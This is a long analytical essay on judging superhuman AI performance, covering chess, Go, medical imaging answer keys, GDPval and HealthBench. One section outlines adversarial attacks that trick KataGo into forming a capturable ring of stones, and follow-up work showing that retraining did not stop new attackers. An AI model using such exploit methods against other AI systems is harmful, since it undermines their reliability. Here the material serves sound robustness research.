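Winning can also show that a program has become better than the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained chess models on written records of Lichess games, using only players below a chosen rating. The models learned to predict the next move from the text of a game, without seeing the board or the rules. Each then played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three strengths. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

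Zhang and colleagues explain the models' advantage over their teachers as the effect of a vote. If many players face similar positions and make different blunders, the most common move is often better than what any one of them would reliably play. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model cannot do better than its best teacher if it chooses moves in the same proportions as its teachers. It can if it nearly always plays its most likely move. In the experiment, the models outperformed their teachers only when they chose moves in this second way.

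The model in Richie and colleagues' simulation benefited in the same way, but nothing outside the labellers could confirm that its answers were better. In chess, game results show that the majority move was better, at least often enough to matter.

Voting did not always help. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training data.

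Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where choosing the majority move made a large difference. A match rate counts decisive and trivial positions equally. It also could not have shown that the models had become better than their teachers.

### Winning against whom?

A record of wins depends on the opponents. Developers often rate a new version of a program by its games against the previous one, and Tian and colleagues warn that this inflates the ratings. A version's rating rises whenever it beats its predecessor, even if it would do worse against older versions. In their own training run, a tournament among many versions showed a temporary loss of strength that did not appear in the usual ratings.

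The tests of AlphaGo Zero have a related weakness. All its opponents were programs, so the evidence that it would beat the best humans is indirect. It beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten them, and by margins that make the conclusion very plausible. But that inference relies on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, and strong Go programs have provided an exception.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo fails to detect the threat. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, but human amateurs can beat the attacker, so no single rating can represent all three results. A Go expert on the research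 team learned the attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One won 65% of its games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. After the developers added examples of that attack to the training, another attacker won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024. KataGo was searching about a thousand times as much per move as Tseng and colleagues think it needs for superhuman play.

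Tseng and colleagues tried two further defences. In the first, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of its games against the final defender, although its training took less than 5% as much computing as the defender's. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, which also lost to ring attacks. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original, and they report that people find all the variations easy to defend against.

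The programs' wins over professionals still stand. KataGo is superhuman at ordinary games against the best players, but it is not unbeatable by people. No one could have learned this from a long winning record, because none of the opponents knew how to attack KataGo. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still described KataGo as state of the art among open-source programs and cited the attacks as a known imperfection. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, so their results do not show whether later ones are vulnerable.

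Shin Jin-seo, the world number one and one of the four professionals who lost every game to the ELF OpenGo prototype, has since beaten KataGo without such tricks, but with a two-stone head start. They played three games in July 2026. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. He lost the first game badly. In the second he chose an opening that used up much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points.

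Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 观察者网, stresses that the conditions were unequal, but cites a Korean newspaper's view that the result was remarkable because KataGo had previously dominated professionals even when it gave them two stones. Three games are too few to show whether two stones make Shin the favourite, and they provide no evidence that he could win without a handicap.

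A proof avoids this dependence on the opponent. A life-and-death problem in Go is to determine whether a particular group of stones can escape capture. A solver program can do this with a tree of moves that includes a response to everything the opponent might try, so the solution holds against any opponent. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems* analyses 83 problems solved this way on the full-sized board. A whole game of Go has far too many possible continuations to solve by this method, so the evidence for complete games still comes from play.

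## What changes in medical imaging when the answer key is the patient's outcome instead of a specialist's reading?

The result of a Go game doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and medicine sometimes has similar answers. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, and death records can show which tumours were dangerous. An outcome label is an answer like these, which comes from a later event or a separate measurement. Many tests of medical AI have instead used specialists' readings of the images, because a panel can produce them within weeks, while outcomes may take years.

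### How discussion changed an answer key

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness. Doctors look for it in photographs of the retina, which they grade on a five-step scale. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs separately, then discuss every photograph they had graded differently until they agreed.

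Each specialist working alone caught between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, judged by the final grades. A majority vote of the three would have caught 88%. Less than 1% of the remaining photographs were false alarms. These figures probably overstate the specialists' accuracy, since the same specialists also decided the final grades.

The discussion changed 113 of the majority's grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade, so the majority had mostly erred by overlooking disease. Krause and colleagues also examined why the majority vote of three other ophthalmologists differed from the final key. The most common reason was missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The next was confusion over marks left on the photograph by dust or a flaw in the camera lens, which can look like disease. The same marks appear in many photographs, so they can cause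 shared errors that voting does not correct.

Mistakes in the majority's key would have counted against a better system. If the final grades are all correct, a system that matched them would report moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs, and 25 of these reports would count as false alarms under the majority's key. The system would also lose points on ten photographs that the majority graded too severely.

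The choice of answer key also affected how much Krause and colleagues, who worked mainly at Google, seemed to have improved their algorithm. They measured the improvement by AUC, the chance that an algorithm scores a randomly chosen photograph showing disease higher than a randomly chosen one showing none.

| Answer key | Original algorithm | Original with sharper images | Final algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
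| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| After discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The last set of improvements raised the AUC by 0.008 on the majority's key and by 0.026 on the final one. The researchers chose the final algorithm's settings using 3,737 photographs that specialists had graded by the same procedure, so some of that difference may come from the algorithm adapting to the habits of such panels.

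Discussion caught oversights, but the specialists also found that the official definitions left grey areas between grades, and they agreed on more precise boundaries. Some of the 113 changes may therefore reflect these new boundaries rather than earlier mistakes.

The panel also saw only the photographs. The final algorithm reported moderate or worse disease in 48 photographs that the panel had judged free of disease. Krause and colleagues say the algorithm tends to over-grade because they set its threshold low to miss few cases, which is probably right for most of these photographs. But if a few of those eyes did have disease that the panel could not see, more discussion of the same photographs would not reveal it.

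### Judging prostate grades by later deaths

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by its growth patterns under a microscope and sort patients into five groups by how aggressive the tumour looks. They disagree in 30% to 50% of cases. *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021) avoided choosing between pathologists by looking at which patients later died of the disease.

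Researchers trained an AI to recognise the growth patterns of prostate cancer, using 112 million image patches that pathologists had labelled. They then ran it on tissue from prostates surgically removed in Graz, Austria. The original pathology reports gave a grade for 1,517 of the patients, half of whom had at least 11 years of follow-up.

The researchers compared the AI with the reports using the C-index. It takes pairs of patients in which one is known to have died of the disease before the other, and measures how often the one who died first had the higher predicted risk. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The AI scored 0.87 and the pathologists' grades 0.79. Only 53 of the patients had died of prostate cancer, so the size of the AI's advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.15.

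Measuring the AI's agreement with the pathologists could not have revealed this advantage. The pathologists had put 436 patients in the three most serious groups, and the AI put 181 of them in its two mildest. None of those 181 died of prostate cancer during follow-up.

The comparison favours the AI in one respect. Wulczyn and colleagues used the deaths of other patients in the same collection to decide how much each growth pattern should add to a patient's risk, while the pathologists' groups followed fixed rules. They report broadly similar results when they converted the AI's measurements directly into the standard groups. They also compared the AI only with routine reports from one hospital, and such reports are known to predict outcomes less well than grades from specialists in urological pathology. The study is good evidence that the AI predicted outcomes better than routine grading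 at that hospital, but it doesn't show whether the AI would do better than the best pathologists.

*Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* describes a system of four risk groups meant to replace the five that pathologists use now. The researchers developed it using data on 2,647 patients with at least ten years of follow-up, and found that it separated patients by risk better than the current groups.

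### Signals that no specialist had labelled

Outcomes can also reveal information in an image that specialists' readings leave out. For example, people whose knee X-rays get the same grade for wear from radiologists can differ greatly in how much pain they have. Researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported rather than the radiologists' grades. On 11,320 X-rays from other patients, its predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades.

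The difference was larger for the gap in reported pain between Black patients and other patients. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of that gap, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Earlier studies had attributed the unexplained part to causes outside the knee, such as stress. The new result suggests that much of the pain had a physical source that the standard scale, developed decades ago in white British populations, does not record. A network trained to copy the scale would probably have missed it too.

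This does not make the network a better radiologist, because the grades describe structural damage and were not designed to predict pain. The network also leaves 84% of the variation in pain unexplained, and the researchers could not say which features of the knee it was using.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, found an even clearer case of information in images that specialists don't read. One network, trained on photographs of the retina, could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. The smaller group appears to be the one whose photographs Krause's specialists had graded. Another network estimated patients' ages with an average error of 3.3 years in the larger group, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age for everyone.

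The patients' records supplied the answer key for sex. Specialists could not have written it by looking at these photographs, because they did not know that the photographs showed a patient's sex. Poplin and colleagues did not test any doctors, so the claim that the networks are superhuman at this task depends on the general belief that doctors cannot do it. That belief is quite secure for sex but less so for age, where a doctor might at least do better than guessing the average age every time.

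Checking predictions against records can also reveal weak results. The estimates of body mass index were off by 3.29 points on average, hardly better than the 3.62 from guessing the mean for everyone. For predicting heart attacks and similar events within five years, the AUC was 0.70, about the same as the 0.72 of an existing risk calculator that uses no photographs.

### When a false alarm comes true

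An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors normally use ultrasound to assess how strongly the heart pumps. It measures the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A team at the Mayo Clinic trained a network to predict from the ECG alone whether the ejection fraction was 35% or lower, then tested it on 52,870 other patients, using ultrasound as the answer key.

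The network detected 86.3% of the weak hearts and correctly cleared 85.7% of the others. The review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* (2026) reports that only about 35% of the network's positive results matched the answer key, because weak hearts are uncommon.

Many of these alarms were partly right. According to the review, 59% of these patients had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%, which is below normal but above the cut-off. The Mayo team also followed patients whose ultrasound had shown no weakness. Those with a positive ECG result were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later as those with a negative one. A second team, using a different network, found a ratio of 3.9 over a median follow-up of 3.2 years.

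*Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* (2025) reports a similar pattern in patients with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring. Of the patients with false alarms, 38% later developed a weak heart, compared with 8.5% of those the network had correctly cleared. Half the patients had less than four months of follow-up.

The alarms were still wrong about whether the heart was weak at the time, which was the question the researchers had asked. But the later diagnoses show that the network had detected something real about these patients that could not count in its favour when it was scored against the ultrasound key. This may have been an early stage of the disease, or it may have been age, high blood pressure or some other risk factor that leaves traces in an ECG. In the second case, the network had identified patients at risk without detecting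 any damage to the heart.

The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (2025) lists about ten studies of ECG networks in which false alarms were associated with a worse prognosis. It uses the word "previvors" for people who seem healthy but are highly prone to a disease.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram model for predicting heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* describes an exception, a network for detecting a kind of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood. Over a median of four years, 2.5% of the patients whom the network had wrongly cleared died of heart disease or were hospitalized with heart failure, compared with 0.5% of those with false alarms. Where the network and the ordinary diagnosis disagreed, the ordinary diagnosis was therefore the better guide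 to what happened next. Researchers have to follow the patients before they can count a false alarm as an early prediction of disease.

### AI marks on mammograms that radiologists cleared

Breast screening produces many such disagreements. In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either finds something suspicious, radiologists meet to decide whether to call the woman back. If they clear her, she normally has no further tests until her next screening. An AI mark on her mammogram is a false alarm under the radiologists' key, and it remains one unless a cancer appears. Doctors call a cancer found between two screenings an interval cancer.

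Several studies have run an AI on the last mammogram before an interval cancer. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* cites a Norwegian study in which the AI gave its highest score, 10 out of 10, to 40% of 305 such mammograms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) puts the figure at about 45% for both an older and a newer version of one program.

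The newer version improved on cancers that radiologists had found at screening, giving its highest score to 93.5% of them, up from 87.1%. It did not improve on interval cancers. A test limited to cancers that radiologists had noticed would have shown clear progress, but it would not have shown the lack of progress on interval cancers, where an AI could add the most.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI also flags women who stay healthy. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* set a threshold at which the AI flagged 7.1% of 4,893 negative mammograms, then applied it to 138 earlier mammograms from 105 women later diagnosed with cancer. The AI flagged 35 of these, or 25%. They came from 24 women, whose cancers the AI could have revealed about 30 months earlier on average. The AI thus flagged mammograms taken before a cancer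 diagnosis more than three times as often as those of women without cancer. But since few women in a screening programme have cancer, most flags would still be false alarms.

A high score could also be right by coincidence, if the AI had marked a harmless spot and cancer later grew somewhere else. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*. They selected women whose cancer was found by radiologists at screening and whose mammograms from two and four years earlier had both ranked in the top tenth of an AI model's risk scores. This gave 43 women for one AI model and 47 for another, with some overlap.

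The two models marked the site of the later cancer in 61% and 57% of the women four years before diagnosis, and in 81% and 75% two years before. The remaining marks were in the wrong place, so judging the models by their scores alone would have credited them with early detections they had not made.

Two experienced radiologists then reviewed the old mammograms, knowing where the cancer had later appeared. In 89% of the correctly marked mammograms from four years before, they still saw either nothing at that spot or something too vague to make a recall likely. A more careful panel would not have helped, since even radiologists who knew where to look would mostly have cleared these women. Only the later cancers showed that the marks were in the right place.

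Martiniussen and colleagues started from known cancers, so they did not count the women with similar marks who stayed healthy. There must have been many, because each model put about 12,900 examinations in its top tenth, while radiologists found 749 cancers at screening in the whole collection.

Radiologists see some missed cancers when they re-examine earlier mammograms. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found visible signs on 31% of 119 Swiss mammograms that had preceded an interval cancer. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) examined 46 interval cancers that followed three-dimensional mammograms. Radiologists judged that 41% of the earlier images had shown no sign of cancer. The AI gave 37% of the images its highest score and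 41% a low one, so it would have missed many of these cancers too.

Researchers can also test the marks straight away with a better scan. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, did this in Stockholm with MRI, which detects more breast cancers than mammography. They ran an AI on the mammograms of 59,354 women and invited for MRI those whom radiologists had cleared but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%. Of the 559 women who had the MRI, 36 had cancer.

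Judged against the radiologists' readings, all 559 high scores would have been false alarms, but at least 36 of the women had cancer, a rate of 64 cancers per 1,000 MRI scans. An earlier Dutch trial, which chose women for MRI because they had very dense breasts, found 16.5 per 1,000. Salim and colleagues designed the AI to consider a woman's general risk and how easily her breast tissue could hide a cancer, as well as suspicious signs, so it could give a high score without detecting a tumour.

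### The Swedish screening trial

A randomised trial in Sweden shows what happens when radiologists use an AI in ordinary screening, which none of these studies does. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the first group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the second, an AI's risk assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI helped them look for cancers.

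The researchers then counted interval cancers. Screening with AI had detected 80.5% of the cancers that came to light, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a correct all-clear. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12% fewer. That difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%.

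The rise in the detection figure came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's paper, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the AI group had kept its rate of 6.4 but had as many interval cancers as the group without AI, its detection figure would still have been about 78%.

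With interval cancers included, the total is about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 6.7 per 1,000 screened without it. Random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal, and chance alone would not easily produce a gap this large. Some of the extra cancers must be ones that would have surfaced after the follow-up, and some might never have surfaced, but both kinds count as successes in the detection figure.

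The trial compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not, so it supports the claim that radiologists find more cancers with AI, but it does not show that the AI alone is more accurate than a radiologist. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that after the first 80,033 women, radiologists using AI had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 without it, a difference still just short of statistical significance.

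### Who gets a biopsy?

A biopsy gives a nearly definitive answer about whether the woman tested has cancer, but doctors mostly perform biopsies on people already suspected of having it. An answer key made from biopsies can therefore leave out cancers that nobody suspected.

In a hypothetical group of 100 women with breast cancer, radiologists detect 70 of the cancers and an AI detects 80. Sixty cancers are detected by both, and ten by neither. The table shows the share of known cancers that each would appear to detect under different answer keys.

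| Cancers that enter the answer key | Number | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 70% | 80% |
| Those the radiologists noticed | 70 | 100% | 86% |
| Those the radiologists noticed, plus half of the rest after follow-up | 85 | 82% | 82% |
| Those that either noticed | 90 | 78% | 89% |

If only the radiologists' suspicions lead to biopsies, the radiologists look perfect and the better AI looks worse. The 20 extra cancers it finds also count as false alarms. Follow-up reduces this bias, but in the example the AI only matches the radiologists once half of the missed cancers have appeared. If the AI's suspicions lead to biopsies too, the ranking is right, although both detection rates are too high.

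The bias reverses when only the AI's alarms lead to further tests. In the example, the AI would then appear to detect 100% of the cancers and the radiologists 75%. Salim and colleagues' trial has this one-sided design, since women with low AI scores had no MRI. It can show that the AI finds cancers that radiologists miss, but not how many the AI misses.

That trial did not fully check the women with high scores either. Only 34% of those invited agreed to take part, and they may have differed from the rest. In 24 women, the MRI showed a lesion that doctors did not biopsy, usually because they could not find it again with ultrasound. Salim and colleagues classed these cases as incomplete instead of counting them as healthy. If any were cancers, the AI did better than the figure of 36 suggests.

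Radiologists often decide what happens after an AI flags a scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which a high AI score sent a mammogram to the radiologists' joint review even if they had not selected it themselves. In that review, radiologists would probably dismiss the kind of mark that Martiniussen's reviewers could not see even with hindsight, so no biopsy would follow.

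An AI in regular use can change which diseases doctors discover. In the EAGLE trial, which *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026) summarises, doctors who received an AI's reading of their patients' ECGs made more new diagnoses of a weak heart within 90 days than doctors who didn't. This is good for the patients, but it also means that later medical records will contain more of the cases the AI can detect, so an AI tested on those records will look somewhat better than it is.

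### Treatment, harmless cancers and the end of follow-up

Treatment can make a correct warning look wrong. If a pathologist reports an aggressive tumour, the patient is more likely to have radiotherapy or hormone treatment, and so less likely to die of the cancer. His survival then counts against the pathologist's grade. In the Austrian prostate study this bias would favour the AI, because doctors had acted on the pathologists' grades, not the AI's. Some of the 181 patients whom the AI had placed in its mildest groups may have survived because a pathologist's more severe grade led to treatment.

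Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether treatment explained the AI's advantage by separating patients with a hospital record of further treatment from those without. Among the 1,327 patients with no such record, the AI still scored higher, 0.85 to 0.77, so treatment is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, although some of these patients may have been treated elsewhere. Once a hospital starts to act on an AI's warnings, treatment will bias the results against the AI, because correct warnings will lead to treatment and then look like false alarms.

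Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime, which is known as overdiagnosis. A biopsy confirms that they are cancers, so finding them counts as a success. This favours the more sensitive reader, which in the Swedish trial was the group with AI. The European panel thinks most of the extra cancers in that trial were a real benefit, because they were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasiveness is some evidence against overdiagnosis, since doctors worry about overdiagnosis most with cancers that have not invaded the surrounding tissue. The small size and clear lymph nodes are less convincing, because a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused symptoms would share both features.

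The results also depend on how long patients are followed. Anyone without a diagnosis when follow-up ends counts as healthy, so an AI's unusually early detection of a cancer counts as a false alarm. With two years of follow-up, many of the marks that Martiniussen and colleagues traced to later cancers would have counted as errors. Longer follow-up corrects this, but a cancer that appears six years after a mammogram may not have existed when the radiologist cleared the patient. It would still count as a miss for the radiologist and as an early detection for an AI that had marked the breast for some other reason.

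Counting deaths avoids the problem of harmless cancers. Counting interval cancers mostly avoids it too, because those cancers have usually caused symptoms. If researchers assign patients at random and follow both groups for the same time, they can compare the number of bad outcomes in each without deciding who was right about any particular scan. But such outcomes are rare, so a trial like the Swedish one would need more than a million women, roughly eleven times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction in interval cancers.

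## What happens when experts rate work that has no answer key?

Researchers usually ask experts to judge finished work such as a business report. A report can be good in many different ways, so nobody can write down the correct one in advance and count matches. No later test will show whether the report was good either, whereas follow-up can eventually show whether a shadow on a mammogram was cancer.

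Researchers commonly use two designs. In one, experts score each piece of work on a scale or against a checklist, and the researchers compare the average scores. In the other, experts see two pieces of work on the same task, without knowing who produced them, and choose the better one. Choosing between two pieces avoids the problem that one expert's 7 may be another's 5. Both designs let a system score higher than people, since an expert can recognise work that is better than their own.

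### What a win rate measures

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which would take an expert about seven hours each on average. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation chose between a model's work and the professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

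In the original GDPval study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. A later conference poster on *GDPval* put the best model at roughly 74%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI did not update the figure for its next two major releases. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported Elo ratings from a variant of the test instead of a win rate against professionals, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

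A figure of 84.9% means that experts preferred the professional's work in only about 15% of comparisons, which is strong evidence that GPT-5.5's work usually looked at least as good to them. However, the poster's 50% line for parity is a little too low, because ties count in the model's favour. If one comparison in ten were a tie, a second professional of equal skill would score 55%.

The win rate does not measure how much better the winning work is. A system that always produced the professional's report with slightly neater charts could win every comparison. Another system could do far better than the professional on half the tasks, lose narrowly on the rest, and score 50%.

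Losses can differ just as much, even when they are counted equally. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's work.

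Disagreement between graders can also make a large lead look smaller. In the original study, two graders of the same comparison agreed 70.8% of the time, with partial credit when only one called a tie. Suppose there were no ties, one piece of work was always truly better, and graders made independent errors. Each grader would have to be right about 82% of the time to agree that often. A system whose work was always better would therefore win only about 82% of its comparisons. GPT-5.5 could score higher because ties count in its favour and experts probably agree more when one piece is much better.

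Graders agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because those models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's, but a low win rate also raises agreement by chance. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who independently picked the professional at random 87.5% of the time would agree on 78% of them.

Presentation seems to matter too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 14% on plain-text tasks but 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. The tasks behind these figures differed, so the file format may not explain the gap. GPT-5 provides more direct evidence, as its win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers told it to check its work, especially the layout. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often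 used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

A system can also beat a professional and still fall short of what an employer wants. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although the two models in the title are much newer than GPT-5.5. This does not contradict the GDPval result, because the tasks were different. GDPval gives models all the context they need, which real jobs often don't. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse.

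Evidence from outside the grading is still limited. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business departments' use of the company's strongest models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a strong positive one.

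### How closely can a system match a rater?

When experts give scores, disagreement between them limits how well any system can predict one expert's scores. Write a rater's score for a piece of work as *X* = *T* + *E*. Here *T* is the average score that a very large pool of similar raters would give, and *E* is this rater's departure from it. If these departures are independent of one another and of *T*, the correlation between two raters is

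*r* = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*)).

This is the reliability of a single rating. A perfect predictor of the pool would always give *T*, and its correlation with one rater would be

Var(*T*) / √(Var(*T*) × (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))) = √*r*.

If two raters correlate at *r* = 0.64, the perfect predictor correlates with either of them at 0.80. No system can do better on new work, because it cannot predict how an individual rater will depart from the shared judgment. A system that correlates with raters at 0.64 only matches how well they correlate with each other, so agreement between raters is not a ceiling for scores, just as it was not for yes-or-no labels.

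Averaging several raters' scores raises the limit. The average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is 0.90 for five raters when *r* is 0.64. The perfect predictor then correlates with the panel's average at 0.95, while a sixth rater correlates with it at 0.76. A good but imperfect system, whose scores correlate with *T* at 0.90, would correlate with the panel's average at 0.85.

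That system predicts the panel better than any similar rater could because it has learned what many raters have in common, as the model in Richie and colleagues' simulation did. A fair comparison tests each panel member against the average of the other members' scores, because including their own score would give them credit for agreeing with themselves.

Whether a system that beats each member of an expert panel counts as "superhuman" depends on the task. A pollster may predict an election better than any voter can without being a better voter. On a question of judgment, such as whether the panel likes an essay, the system can beat each member but not the panel itself, though it can still be very useful to someone who cannot afford a panel. If the panel is estimating a fact, the system might be more accurate than the panel or might merely predict its mistakes, and the ratings are not enough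 to tell which.

### Predicting which emotion people will see

In GoEmotions, where the answer is purely a matter of judgment, people tagged 58,000 Reddit comments with 28 categories, such as joy, gratitude and "neutral". Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* discusses the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!", which five people tagged in five different ways. The final answer key kept only labels that at least two people had chosen, so the answer for this comment was "approval", which three of the five had not picked.

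The researchers who built the collection also trained a model on this key, and it reached an F1 of 0.46. Kucharski calculated that it predicted the key better than 87% of the individual labellers did. But the model had learned to predict the result of a rule for combining labels, and the key contains no information about what the commenters felt. The model also did poorly at first on other collections of emotional text, and improved only with further training on each collection's labels.

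*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the lowest error rate any model could achieve on GoEmotions, a dataset of comments that people labelled by emotion. If 60% of labellers would call a comment grateful and 40% would call it relieved, the best possible answer is "grateful", but a randomly chosen labeller would still disagree with it 40% of the time. The lowest achievable error rate is the average of this unavoidable error over all the comments.

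GoEmotions has only about 3.4 labellers per comment, too few to show whether opinion splits 60–40 or 90–10. Inoshita tested a widely available model on a seven-category version, and it disagreed with a randomly chosen labeller 38.8% of the time. Estimates of how much of that error was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method, so the model may have had plenty of room for improvement or none.

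A figure above 100% would mean the model had done better than the best possible system. Inoshita treats this as a warning that the estimate is wrong rather than as superhuman performance. After varying the remaining settings, Inoshita claims only that at least about 33% of the model's error is unavoidable. Even this applies only to these labellers and categories, since a group that agreed more would leave less unavoidable error.

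### Could doctors improve on a model's answers?

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers questions that mix fact and judgment. AI models respond to 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and a grading model checks each response against criteria doctors wrote. OpenAI also had doctors write responses, some from scratch and some with models' responses to refer to. The doctors improved on responses from the September 2024 models but could not raise the scores of responses from the stronger April 2025 models.

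This could mean that the newer answers were already as good as doctors could make them, or that the checklists missed the doctors' improvements. Doctors do not normally write chatbot answers, and a long answer has more chances to satisfy a checklist than a short one. OpenAI now adjusts for length on a later version of the test, HealthBench Professional. There, *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 63.4%, compared with 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

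The grading also reflects doctors' disagreements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 doctors' judgments of whether an answer met a particular criterion. At least two doctors judged each of the 29,511 cases, and they split on 22.5% of them. Because 77% of all the verdicts were positive, about 65% agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.38. If that is taken as the reliability of one doctor's verdict, even a perfect predictor of doctors' opinions would correlate with a single doctor's verdicts at only about 0.62.

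Differences in strictness explained little of the doctors' disagreement, accounting for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between the criteria accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to doctors reacting differently to particular cases. This overstates the disagreement, because the remainder also includes real differences in quality between answers, which the doctors may all have recognised.

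They also found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that doctors would disagree, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Better-written test cases might therefore reduce disagreement, although these factors explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

GPT-4.1, the grading model, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. In the formula, that puts its agreement near *r*, the level of an ordinary rater, and below √*r*.

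### Translation and the choice of raters

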